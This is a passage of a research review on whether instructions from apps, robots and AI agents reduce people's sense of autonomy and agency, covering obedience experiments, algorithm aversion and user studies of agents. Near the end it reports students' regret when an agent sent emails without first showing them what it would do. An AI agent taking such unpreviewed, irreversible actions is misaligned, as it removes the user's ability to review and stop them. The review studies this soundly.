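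Choice alone is not enough, but this does limited damage to the theory, because choice is only one of several supports for autonomy, as Patall, Cooper and Wynn (2010) describe it in their study of school homework. And if choosing means endorsing what one does, having options helps only if at least one of them is worth endorsing. Results from factories are consistent with this. Workers who use collaborative robots reported more autonomy when the robot helped as needed than when it helped constantly or not at all, although younger workers preferred no help. Constant help involves no orders, but it may leave workers with little to do that they consider their own.

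Glawe and colleagues compare the studies with a framework called METUX, which separates the levels at which technology can affect a person's needs, including the interface, the task, and life as a whole. Most robot studies measured only the interface and the task. This matters for the van driver, because her app could offer a choice of voices and map styles while her employer fixed every stop. She might rate the interface as respectful and still feel pushed around all day.

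*Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) tested a chatbot that guided couples through sharing personal feelings, and people felt their autonomy was strongly supported in every version. The paper takes this as a sign that agents can support autonomy through specific tactics rather than simply by guiding less. But because the versions scored alike, the comparison can't show which tactics, if any, were responsible. Overall, there is some evidence that the methods of good teachers and managers also work when machines use them, but much less evidence about which ones do.

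### Work that feels hollow

AI can also reduce motivation without telling people what to do. Fortune (2025) reported on four experiments by Yukun Liu, Suqing Wu and colleagues in which people did tasks such as writing a performance review for a subordinate. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone. ChatGPT improved the work on the first task, but when its users moved on to the second, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. The researchers think people felt disconnected from the work because they were not fully in charge of what they produced.

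Nobody put these people under pressure, so the result doesn't directly support the view that pressure is the problem. A self-determination theorist would say that ChatGPT left them fewer chances to feel competent and autonomous. A simpler explanation is that writing a review by hand feels duller after you've watched a machine write one in seconds.

In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) followed 43 software engineering students for a semester while teams built a web application and could use AI freely. Some students let AI make decisions until they could no longer understand their own code. One said the work "doesn't feel like my work", another called it "kind of empty", and a third described the process as "magic, make me this code". Cassee and colleagues call such work hollow and suggest that deadlines undermined the students' autonomy, and that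 working beside an AI that seemed to know more undermined their competence.

On this reading, most of the pressure came from the course, and students used AI to cope with it. Several said they turned to AI because they had no time to ask a teammate or a teacher. Some regained control after the teachers relaxed the deadlines and taught them how to work with AI, for example by editing its plan before it wrote any code. Cassee and colleagues warn that AI wasn't the only cause, since some students found the project pointless. They also interpreted the students' comments with the theory in mind, so the comments are more useful as illustrations of the theory than as a test of it.

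*Validating the AIM–N* reports a similar pattern in a survey of students. Those who used AI more often were more likely to feel that their assignments were pointless and that they worked because of deadlines and pressure. The associations were moderate, at about 0.30 on a standardized scale. Heavy users did not value learning any less. Heavy use may make work feel pointless, but Cassee and colleagues' focus groups suggest that pressure can also lead students to use AI.

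Other students become more motivated with AI. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a meta-analysis, describes Iranian students of English whose writing and motivation improved more with ChatGPT-assisted teaching than without it. Chinese university students who used Duolingo and related tools for eight weeks also became more motivated, apparently because they felt more in control and less anxious. These students used AI to practise a skill, whereas in the performance review task ChatGPT did the writing. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that people who play a passive part in the early stages of creative work can end up less satisfied and produce worse results.

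A person can hand work over without losing her autonomy, though. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 young Americans about dependence on chatbots and argue that chronic use and delegation can reduce autonomy. The 74 who called themselves dependent agreed more strongly than the rest that they used chatbots to make life easier and to improve their abilities. Both are reasons a person could endorse. By Deci and Ryan's standard, delegation reduces a person's autonomy when it feels compulsive or when she would disown her reasons for it, and frequent use alone doesn't show either.

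### Whether a reason works as information or as respect

When a manager explains an order, the employee learns why the task matters and that the manager thought she deserved an explanation. It's hard to tell which of these makes the order feel acceptable. Ryan, Deci and colleagues (2021) point out that people are sensitive to others' motives and feel more grateful to those who help them willingly. If reasons work mainly as a sign of goodwill, they may work less well when they come from an app, which has no goodwill.

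The evidence is mixed on whether giving any explanation at all counts as respect. Sankaran and colleagues' explanations clearly helped in only one of eight apps, navigation, where a driver could use the information. But in the thermostat experiment, weather data made people less angry even though it barely justified the change, perhaps because they felt that someone had taken the trouble to explain.

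People might also respond to courtesy from a machine. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* cites decades of experiments in which people treated machines that gave conversational cues as if they were people, often while denying it. A robot that acknowledges a child's bad mood may therefore comfort her even though it feels nothing. Such responses would help the theory's methods carry over to machines, but they would also let a company make a controlling system feel supportive with a few kind sentences.

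A person may not share the reason she is given for an instruction, even if it is true and politely stated. Suppose a dispatch app tells a courier to turn left because that lets the company fit two more deliveries into her shift. If the company pays her by the delivery, she may be glad to turn. If it pays her by the hour and penalizes detours, she understands the instruction but turns left because of the penalty.

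## The view that an instructed action feels less like one's own

Suppose the company drops its penalty for detours, and the courier now agrees that the left turn is better. Self-determination theorists would expect her to make it willingly. Some cognitive neuroscientists suspect that the turn would still feel less like her own because she did not choose it. On their account, people feel that an action is theirs partly because they chose it, so an instruction weakens that feeling even when it is polite and has a good reason behind it.

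The account extends a common theory of how people come to feel that they cause things, outlined by Endo, Fröhner and colleagues (2020) in *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction*. The nervous system compares the movement a person intends with what her senses report, and if the two match, she feels that she caused the result. They match for the courier even when the app ordered the turn, because she moves the handlebars and the street swings round as she expected. But the order removes an earlier stage, in which she would have chosen between turning left and going straight on. There is some evidence that this stage matters. Barlas (2022), in *Sense of Agency in Individual and Joint Actions*, describes experiments in which people pressed a key to sound a piano chord, with one to four keys to choose from. They reported more control over the chord when they had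 several keys than when they had only one.

### Judging the gap before a tone

Researchers can ask people how much an action felt like their own, but someone who has just hurt another person on orders has a reason to understate this. Many researchers therefore also measure *intentional binding*, the tendency to judge the interval between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is.

In the older version of the method, a person watches a clock on a screen and reports when she pressed a key or heard a tone. If the key press produces the tone, people report the press as later and the tone as earlier than when each happens alone. According to *Beyond the “urge to move”*, this shift does not occur when someone else moves the person's finger, or when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes it twitch.

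A newer version skips the clock. A person presses a key, a tone sounds a fraction of a second later, and she estimates the gap in milliseconds. If the real gap was 500 ms and she answers 400, her binding score is

actual gap − estimated gap = 500 − 400 = 100 ms

Researchers take a higher score as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. A single score means little because people are bad at estimating the gap. In one of the experiments on orders, their estimates missed the true gap by more than 200 ms on average. Researchers therefore average dozens of trials in each condition and look only at whether the average differs between conditions.

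### Taking money and giving shocks on orders

Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, used this method to study people who harm someone on orders. They paired women students who did not know each other and sat them face to face with a keyboard between them. On each trial, one woman pressed one key to take five pence from her partner or another key to leave the money alone. Either key produced the same tone after 200, 500 or 800 ms, and she wrote down her estimate of the delay. In a second group, the first key gave the partner a painful electric shock instead, and the woman who pressed it still earned five pence. The partners later swapped places, so each knew what the other had felt.

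For 60 trials the person chose freely while the experimenter looked away. For another 60 the experimenter stood next to her, watched, and told her each time whether to cause the harm. In two control conditions, nobody lost money or got a shock. In one the person pressed the space bar whenever she liked, and in the other the experimenter pushed her finger down on it.

People judged the gap at 437 ms on average under orders and 370 ms when they chose freely. The true average was 500 ms, so orders cut the binding score from 130 ms to 63 ms, or by about half. Estimates under orders did not differ reliably from those made when the experimenter pushed the person's finger. The effect was similar for money and shocks. It also did not depend on whether harm followed. An order *not* to shock lengthened the judged gap much as an order to shock did, so guilt about a particular shock is a poor explanation.

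A second experiment, with 20 women and shocks only, gave similar estimates (425 ms under orders and 366 ms when they chose freely). Caspar and colleagues also asked how responsible people had felt in each condition. The averages were 87% for free choice, 35% for orders and 18% when the experimenter pushed their fingers. So people distinguished obeying from having their fingers pushed, even though their time estimates for the two were similar.

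The brain's response to the tone, recorded by electrodes on the scalp, was about a quarter smaller under orders than after a free choice. Caspar and colleagues take this to mean that people process the results of ordered actions less, as if someone else had caused them. But the response was also smaller under orders than when the experimenter pushed the person's finger, and it's hard to see how an ordered press could be more passive than that. Perhaps people attend less to a tone when somebody is standing over them.

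Another weakness of the design is that the free trials always came before the ordered ones, because Caspar and colleagues did not want the orders to influence the free choices. If people's estimates rose as they tired, the increase would look like an effect of the orders.

The word "coercion" in the title can also mislead, because nobody threatened the participants. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues later acknowledged, in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020), that researchers could not ethically use coercion in the strict sense. Brigaglia, a legal philosopher who interprets these experiments in *Obedience and control* (2026), calls the condition "obedience" instead.

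### People who keep the feeling and people who lose it

Orders do not affect everyone equally. In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (2021), Caspar, Beyer and colleagues repeated the shock experiment with one member of each pair in a brain scanner. A recorded voice said "Give a shock", "Don't give a shock" or "You can decide". For the 25 people in the scanner, orders made no difference to binding on average. For the 25 outside it, orders reduced binding by 16 ms, a quarter of the 2016 effect. That reduction was significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for a change in the predicted direction alone.

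Ratings of responsibility still fell by more than half in the scanner. The people whose ratings fell most also tended to lose the most binding, though the correlation was modest (.38). Those who kept their binding under orders had relatively more activity in part of the medial frontal gyrus, a region linked to resolving conflict between competing plans. Caspar and colleagues suggest that these people were trying to act autonomously. They attribute the weak average effect partly to the experimenter being in another room. They note that in the 1960s, Stanley Milgram's volunteers, ordered to give what they believed were severe shocks, disobeyed far more often when the orders came by telephone. If they are right, an order from a phone or a screen may weaken the sense of agency less than one from a person nearby.

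In 2020, Caspar and colleagues studied people who take orders for a living by comparing junior officer cadets with civilian students. Orders reduced binding in the civilians but not in the cadets. The cadets already showed less binding than the civilians when they chose freely, so orders had less to reduce, and the cadets had not kept their sense of agency under orders. A follow-up found the same pattern in junior cadets and privates, while senior cadets, who had trained longer as officers, resembled civilians. It made no difference whether a captain or a civilian gave the orders.

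These results may mean that years of following orders dull a person's sense of agency in general and that training people to take responsibility restores it. But Caspar and colleagues compared different people at one time rather than following the same people through training, so the groups may have differed from the start. They did check whether cadets with a strong sense of agency were more likely to stay in the army, and found that those who stayed had a weaker sense of agency than those who left.

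A more serious problem is that their two measures gave conflicting results. In the follow-up, orders reduced junior cadets' brain response to the tone but not their binding, and the reverse was true for senior cadets. If both measures reflect a person's sense of agency, orders should affect them similarly.

*Neural correlates of the sense of agency* (2025), another brain-scanner study, reports less binding when people followed orders than when they acted freely, both for those who pressed the key and for those in the role of commander. The brain activity that went with binding did not differ reliably between officer cadets and civilians. But according to Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain*, the study had 19 cadets and 24 civilians, which is too few to rule out moderate differences. Axel Cleeremans, one of the researchers, also notes in the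 BIAL Foundation's *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?* (2025) that the results might differ for people of low rank who only carry out orders.

People who give orders also seem to feel less that the resulting action is their own. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, had volunteers take turns as commander, key-presser and victim, and found reduced binding in both the commanders and those who obeyed them. According to Brigaglia, the commanders nevertheless rated themselves 81% responsible, against 41% for people who obeyed.

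Self-determination theorists would expect a person who shares the aims of whoever gives an order to feel more like the author of what she does. Le and Caspar, in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, point out that the opposite is also possible, since someone who identifies with an authority may hand over responsibility more easily. In their study, participants who identified weakly with the experimenter had more binding when they refused to give a shock than when they obeyed, while those who identified strongly showed no such difference. One could read this as mild support for self-determination theory, with obedience reducing the sense of agency less when a person accepts where the order comes from. But the lack of a difference is weak evidence, and *A neuroscience approach to investigating how hierarchy influences moral behaviour* reports a result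 that points the other way. Military participants had a weaker sense of agency when they disobeyed, although disobeying is surely a choice.

### Robots and computers that name the key

*When robots tell you what to do* (Barlas, 2019) involves no harm to anyone, which makes it a better model for most advice from machines than experiments in which someone gets hurt. In the first experiment, 60 people pressed a left or a right key and heard a tone. In one block of 80 trials they chose the key, in another a human said "Left!" or "Right!", and in a third the instruction came from Zora, a small humanoid robot. Barlas told half of them that Zora made its own decisions and the other half that its instructions were pre-programmed. Another block, in which people did not act voluntarily, served as the baseline for measuring binding.

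People had more binding and reported more control when they chose the key. It made no difference whether a human or a robot gave the instructions, or whether people believed that the robot decided for itself. A second experiment with 48 people, in which the keys produced neutral, positive or negative images, gave the same result. People also felt more in control when the image was positive, whoever had picked the key. Edwards (2025), in the McMaster University master's thesis *Social influences on the sense of agency*, agrees with Barlas that the sense of agency is highest when people choose freely, but found less binding and lower control ratings after a chatbot's instructions than after a human's. It therefore remains unclear whether instructions from machines and humans have different effects.

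The effect is modest when nothing is at stake. Whether people chose the key accounted for 6% to 11% of the variation in Barlas's measures, after setting aside stable differences between people. The equivalent figures for people's interval judgments in Caspar and colleagues' 2016 experiments were 31% and 49%. The designs differ too much for an exact comparison, but an order to hurt someone probably affects people more than an instruction to press the left key does.

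In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) took a decision away from people in stages. They had 43 students inflate a balloon on a screen. The balloon earned more money the bigger it grew, but nothing if it burst. Students pressed a key to start the inflation, which then continued by itself until they stopped it. After each balloon, they rated from 1 to 7 how much in control they had felt.

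| How the inflation started | Felt control |
|---|---|
| The student pressed any key at any time | 5.12 |
| The student pressed a key that the computer named, at any time | 4.58 |
| The student pressed a key that the computer named, within two seconds of its signal | 4.10 |
| The computer started it | 3.77 |

The largest drop came when the computer named the key, even though every key did the same thing. Chen and Zhang mixed the four kinds of trial at random, so tiredness can't explain the result. But they had first explained sense of agency to the students with examples, which may have suggested the answers the researchers expected.

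### Help that fits what the person is doing

Endo and colleagues tested whether physical help from a machine weakens a person's sense of agency, as it should if every machine contribution does. In their study, 22 people held a handle and moved a cursor to whichever of three targets lit up. In some blocks a motor pushed the handle towards the lit target, in others it pushed towards a wrong target, and in the rest it did nothing. People estimated how far the cursor lagged behind their hand, which gave a binding score. They also rated statements such as "I felt as if I were controlling the movement of the cursor."

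Endo and colleagues report that people felt more agency with well-aimed help although they contributed less, but this is true only in comparison with badly aimed help. People supplied 77% of the force that moved the cursor when the help pushed in the right direction and 80% when it pushed in the wrong one. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated their agency at 0.68 with the right push, 0.56 with the wrong push, and 0.76 with no push. Only the difference between the wrong push and no push was statistically reliable.

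Binding was strongest with the correct push (78 ms, against 56 ms unaided and 47 ms with the wrong push), which would fit a gain in agency. But the overall difference between the three conditions could have been due to chance, and the pattern did not appear at the longest lag. The safest conclusion is that well-fitted help takes away little of a person's sense of agency and might add to it.

This is weaker evidence against the choice account than it first appears. A light showed people where to go in all three conditions, so nobody chose a target, and the motor could only affect the movement that followed. In terms of Kong's levels, the experiment concerns moving, not deciding. It suggests that a driver could let the car help her steer and still feel that she was driving, as long as it steered where she meant to go.

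Information can also help people feel in control. In another of Chen and Zhang's experiments, a system sometimes warned students partway through inflating a balloon. Students felt more in control when they knew a warning would appear 80% of the time (3.91) than when they knew it would appear 20% of the time (3.46). They still decided when to stop, so the warning was more like a traffic report than an instruction. A navigation app could offer the same kind of help.

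### Whether binding measures agency at all

Critics of the method think that binding shows only that a person believes one event caused another. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* cites evidence that a causal link is necessary and sufficient for the effect in adults, regardless of intention. It also describes an experiment in which children aged 4 to 11 showed about as much binding when a machine started the event as when they started it themselves. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* lists predictability and attention as other possible causes of binding.

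A mathematical model explains how belief in a cause could shorten the gap. People learn to expect effects soon after their causes. Their sense of timing is imprecise, so once they judge that the key caused the tone, they correct their estimates towards what they expect:

judged time of tone − judged time of press ≈ expected gap between cause and effect

In *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency*, this rule holds for involuntary movements too. Experiments have found that a press and a tone can seem further apart in time when a magnetic pulse moves the finger, and the model attributes this to people perceiving the movement late. Defenders of intentional binding have long treated that finding as evidence for their view. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that the early experiments had methodological shortcomings, that later ones found comparable binding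 without any intended action, and that intention has at most a small effect.

In their 2021 paper, Caspar and colleagues accept that binding can occur without voluntary action, for example when people watch actions in a virtual environment. They argue that researchers must therefore compare conditions that differ in only one respect. In their experiment, people pressed the key themselves, and it caused the tone just as reliably, whether they were following orders or choosing freely. Any difference in binding must then come from who chose.

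The reply is sound but incomplete. A belief about causes can't easily explain a gap between two conditions with the same causes, but attention might, since listening for an order and making up one's own mind are different mental tasks. Awkwardly, the experiment that Caspar and colleagues cite as well matched also has the smallest effect, 16 ms outside the scanner and none inside it.

Others defend a weaker link between binding and the sense of agency. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* rejects the idea that binding depends on predicting one's own movements, but allows that binding could still contribute to a sense of agency by making an action and its effect seem closer together. Brigaglia separates an immediate feeling, which binding may measure, from a later judgement about one's own role, which ratings measure. That would explain why binding and ratings often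 agree only loosely, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because any disagreement between them can be attributed to the difference between feeling and judgement.

The ratings, which fell under instruction in every one of these experiments that compared it with free choice, seem to deserve more weight. But someone who acts on an order does share responsibility with whoever gave it, so a rating of 35% may be a fair assessment rather than a sign that orders distort the feeling.

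### From key presses to junctions

If the account is right, a navigation app's designers can't restore a driver's sense of agency by rewording "turn left". They would have to leave her something to decide, perhaps by showing two routes with their times. This is an inference, because neither Caspar's nor Barlas's experiments varied the tone of the orders or gave reasons for them. The instructions to press a left or right key had no reason behind them, since neither key was better, whereas a navigation app usually has information that the driver lacks.

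The timescales also differ greatly. Binding concerns the gap of less than a second between a key press and a tone, whereas a driver may not know for twenty minutes whether a turn was good. By then, her sense of having chosen the route probably depends on what she remembers and how the trip went. Barlas found that people felt more in control after a positive outcome, so a quick arrival might make the route feel more like the driver's own.

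A weaker sense of agency is also different from a loss of autonomy or a feeling of being controlled. Chen and Zhang's students felt less in control when the computer named the key, but nothing suggests that they resented it. The account explains why an instructed turn might feel less like the driver's own, but explaining why that would bother her requires another theory.

The military results raise the worry that a courier who follows an app all day might, over time, come to feel that what she does in her free time is less her own. But soldiers' lives differ from couriers' in many ways besides the number of orders they receive, and the evidence from soldiers is mixed.

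Finally, people in these experiments had little practical freedom to refuse. In the scanner experiment, both buttons worked on every trial, so participants could have ignored any order, but on average they disobeyed only 1.4 of 48. Le and Caspar note that in their version nobody explicitly tells participants that they may decide otherwise. A driver usually knows that she can ignore her app. Knowing this may preserve much of the sense of agency that orders take away in the laboratory, or it may make little difference if she never ignores the app in practice.

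## The view that people need to be able to steer the system

Many researchers in human-computer interaction think people feel controlled by a system's directions when they cannot correct, refuse or stop the system. A driver who always chooses to follow her navigation app may still be better off than one who has to follow it.

On this view, people need to be able to refuse instructions because every adviser makes mistakes. A driver who can reject a navigation app's bad turn is only briefly irritated by it, but one who can't has reason to resent even good instructions, because nothing protects her from the next bad one. The power to refuse matters even if she never uses it, much as train passengers like having an emergency brake they never expect to pull.

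On this view, even a polite app that explained itself would feel controlling if the driver couldn't overrule it.

### Four powers

A person can steer a system in several ways. She can *set the goal*, as the driver does by typing in her sister's address. She can *edit the advice*, for example by moving the route off the motorway. She can *choose when to get help*, perhaps by turning on the voice only when she is lost. And she can *override* the system by driving straight on when told to turn. A person may have only some of these powers. A passenger in a self-driving taxi, for example, sets the destination but may not be able to change the route.

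*Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much it matters who sets the goal. The researchers described four household robots to 21 people, who rated from 1 to 5 how much control, responsibility and so on they would feel with each. One robot moved only when the user drove it by remote control. The table gives the researchers' statistical estimates of how much lower the other three scored.

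| Robot | Felt agency compared with driving it oneself |
|---|---|
| Learns chores from the user's demonstrations, then works alone | −0.87 |
| Works alone on the manufacturer's program | −1.88 |
| A professional elsewhere drives it | −2.00 |

The middle figure combines three estimates: −0.865 because the robot works alone, −1.996 because an outsider is involved, and a correction of +0.980 because both are true. An outsider's involvement therefore reduced people's sense of agency more than the robot's independence did. People seem able to keep much of the feeling of control when a machine acts alone if they taught it what to do.

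The study was small, and most of the participants were young women at an American university who had only imagined using the robots. The description of the robot that learns from demonstrations also included the user's ability to take over at any time, so the robot's rating reflects the power to override it as well as the power to set its goal.

Setting a goal may not be enough if the goal is vague. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), people instructed a computer, which then acted and produced an outcome. People showed binding, an indirect sign of feeling in control, for the computer's action but not for the outcome. When asked directly, they judged that they had caused the outcome only if their instruction was specific and the outcome was meaningful. Someone who asks an agent to "plan my weekend" may therefore feel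 less responsible for the plan than someone who names the town and the train.

Making many small choices doesn't necessarily amount to setting the goal either. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, tested a tool that shows people what an AI system has assumed about their request before it makes a picture, story or video. People can then change the assumptions or answer questions about what they want. All eight testers said the questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools did. But one tester, who had picked from the system's options at every step, felt no ownership of the result and was no longer sure they had wanted it. The testers worked at the researchers' own institution and there was no control group, so the study illustrates this problem but is weak evidence of how common it is.

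### Editing an algorithm's advice

The best-known evidence for the steering view concerns people's ability to correct an algorithm. People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they make more mistakes themselves. Researchers call this *algorithm aversion*. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could correct it.

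"Overcoming Algorithm Aversion" (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) describes an experiment in which 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 American school students to predict how the students had ranked on a maths test. People could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could also use a statistical model, which they knew missed the true rank by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own for all 20 students, and 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among people who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule it for 10 of the 20 students. Both of these groups also made smaller errors and earned more money than the first group.

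Two later experiments found the same pattern with different tasks. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, 2021) had 157 German students forecast share prices. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, 2025) had 280 people predict how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour.

| Experiment | Chose the algorithm when they couldn't edit it | Chose it when they could edit it a little |
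|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, test ranks | 32% | 76% |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues, share prices | 44% | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues, bicycle hire | 51% | 74% |

Gubaydullina and colleagues let a third group of students choose how much weight the algorithm gave to market mood, but not change its forecasts. In that group, 58% chose the algorithm. The researchers conclude that people want the final say over results and that influence over the inputs is not enough. Their data don't establish this, because with about 50 people per group, 58% is not reliably different from the other groups' 44% and 69%. The researchers had also told the students that market mood had only a moderate effect on the price.

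Bohlen and colleagues showed half of their participants graphs of how the model used the weather and the time of day. Among those who saw the graphs, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result fits Sankaran and colleagues' finding that explaining how an app works rarely makes people feel more autonomous. But people saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and may not have studied them.

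These experiments measured whether people would use an algorithm, which doesn't show whether they felt free. Dietvorst and colleagues came closer to measuring that feeling in a further experiment, in which 818 people each had to follow a particular method for ten forecasts. People who had to submit the model's forecasts unchanged were less satisfied with the process than people who could edit them. Those who could make only limited edits were about as satisfied as those who could make any edits they liked.

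People also want to be able to edit advice from other people. In another of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, the option to make small changes raised the share of people who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

### Whether keeping the decision costs performance

Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people's edits often made the model's forecasts worse. Whether letting people steer reduces accuracy overall depends on what they would have done without that option.

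In Gubaydullina and colleagues' experiment, students who forecast alone missed the share price by €18.3 on average. Students who used the algorithm missed it by €13.4 when they couldn't edit the forecasts and €13.5 when they could. A group's average error is then roughly

(share who use the algorithm × their error) + (share who forecast alone × their error)

Without editing, this is 0.44 × 13.4 + 0.56 × 18.3, or about €16.1. With editing, it is 0.69 × 13.5 + 0.31 × 18.3, or about €15.0. The edits cost users of the algorithm about 12 cents, but the group as a whole gained more than a euro because more people used the algorithm.

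If nobody could refuse the algorithm, banning edits would work best, bringing the average error down to €13.4. So a company whose customers can leave has a commercial reason to let them steer, but an employer whose couriers must use the app has much less of one.

Limiting how much people can edit a model's forecasts can protect accuracy. After the first ten forecasts, Dietvorst and colleagues let people choose a method for ten more. Those who chose to edit the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who chose the model unchanged (18.2). People who chose to edit freely missed by 20.3, and people who chose to forecast alone missed by 24.5. Because people picked their own methods, some of the gaps may reflect differences between the people who chose each one. Dietvorst and colleagues add that tight limits could do harm when a person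 knows something the algorithm doesn't, such as a driver who sees a fallen tree across the road.

*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) studied a case where people could not walk away from the system. Each participant led a team that assembled a Lego model in a mock factory. The team included a robot that could fetch kits of parts and a human assistant who could fetch and build. In one version, the participant decided who did which task. In the second, participants picked their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest. In the third, the robot assigned every task. The robot chose the order of the tasks in all three versions.

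People preferred the robot to allocate all the tasks, although Gombolay and colleagues had expected them to like sharing the decisions best and to prefer deciding everything to deciding nothing. The more authority people had, the less smoothly the team worked and the less they wanted to work with the robot again. The robot was also better than people at allocating tasks, which is hard under tight time limits. People working with the robot tended to give themselves too much of the work.

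This result counts against the simplest version of the steering view, because people were happiest with no say in who did what. A defender could reply that everyone wanted the Lego model finished, so participants lost only the chore of assigning tasks. Gombolay and colleagues also note that workers may feel devalued when software assigns their tasks, and that this could eventually harm productivity, which a single short session can't test. But the result does show that people don't want every power of steering for its own sake, particularly when using it is hard work and slows the team.

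Leaving decisions to a robot can also make it harder for people to take those decisions back. In a doctoral thesis on robots that schedule work, Gombolay (2017) found that people became less aware of the situation as the robots gained autonomy. Chin and colleagues' definition of control implies that this loss of awareness matters, because someone who cannot sense what is happening cannot intervene well. For example, a driver who has followed forty instructions from a navigation system can leave the route at any junction, but she may not know which way to go.

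### When help arrives

How much a system helps, and when, can also affect whether people feel in charge. Glawe and colleagues' review showed that factory workers reported more autonomy with a robot that helped as needed than with one that helped constantly. Didion and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Coyle and others in which a little help from a computer preserved people's sense of agency, while a lot of help reduced it even when it got them to their goal.

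Whether people asked for the help may matter as much. Dana Harari and Ofra Amir reported in 2025 that people reading workplace scenarios felt more threatened by AI help, and were less willing to accept it, when no one had asked for it. Harari and Amir attribute this to a threat to people's self-image rather than to their freedom. If they are right, reminding people that they are free to refuse would not solve the problem, because an unrequested offer can still imply that they aren't coping.

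People's need to steer an agent doesn't mean it should ask permission for everything. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 450 people in the US use an agent that wrote messages for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. Each person first gave some facts about themselves that they did not want the others to know, which some versions of the agent could access. The agent either sent every message without asking, asked for approval every time, or asked only when a separate AI model detected sensitive information.

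People whose agent asked only about risky messages felt more in control, and were better at spotting leaks of private information, than people whose agent always asked. The estimated gain in perceived control was 0.48, with a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.84. People whose agent always asked were no more trusting, and no less worried about privacy, than people whose agent never asked.

One likely reason is that people soon approve every message out of habit, but pay attention to a rare request. The person therefore has less formal power but perhaps more influence in practice. That influence also depends on the AI model that looks for risks, and on whoever decides what counts as a risk, because they determine when the person is asked. If the model misses a secret, the message goes out without anyone seeing it, and the person has no reason to feel less in control.

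Being able to override a system helps little once it has done something that can't be undone. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send email, for five everyday tasks. The students trusted it least when it emailed a professor (3.10 out of 5), and this was also when they most wanted it to ask first (4.65 out of 5). They were less wary when it checked whether their coursework was ready to submit, although a mistake there could have lowered their marks. Pochampally and colleagues think this is because the students could verify the check themselves, while an email is visible to someone else and cannot be recalled.

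The students also regretted some actions they rated as successful, because the agent had not first shown them what it was about to do. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*. It is good evidence that people can object to losing a decision even when they have no complaint about the result, though it comes from 20 students who were new to agents.

### Practical and meaningful tasks

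Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of agents. Many respondents were happy for an agent to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final decision. They were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than tasks involving their health or job. Their willingness to hand over communication may be compatible with the students' reaction to the email, because a person can want an agent to write her emails and still want to press "send" herself.

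Wheeler and colleagues also found that people wanted less automation when they feared it would make an activity less fulfilling. Being able to override an agent does little to address that fear. If someone enjoys choosing presents for her family, an agent that chooses them for her takes over the part she likes, even if it chooses well and lets her veto each one.

Chen, Slade and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Loss of Autonomy and Personal Control*, argue that earlier researchers had treated the loss of autonomy and the loss of personal control as the same thing. They developed separate survey questions for each, then asked one group of people about self-driving cars and another about systems that shop on a person's behalf. Loss of personal control had more influence on people's acceptance of self-driving cars, which they class as practical, while loss of autonomy mattered more for shopping,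 which they class as meaningful.

Personal control here seems close to perceived controllability. If so, the steering view may better explain the discomfort of a passenger whose car won't let her brake than that of a shopper whose agent has bought a coat for her. A return button would let the shopper reverse the purchase, but she still wouldn't have chosen the coat. The contrast rests on only two activities, though, and they differ in more than meaning. Control may matter so much in a car because losing it can kill someone.

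### Counting the outcomes a person can reach

Some researchers have turned the steering view into a quantity that an agent can maximize. They call it *empowerment*, and it measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the person's actions and the states that result:

empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

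A is the person's action and S′ is the state that follows. H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about that state before learning what the person did, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is how much the action reveals about the outcome. "Max" means the difference is calculated for the pattern of choices that makes it largest, so the measure depends on what the person could do rather than what she usually does. This matches the idea that a power counts even if nobody uses it.

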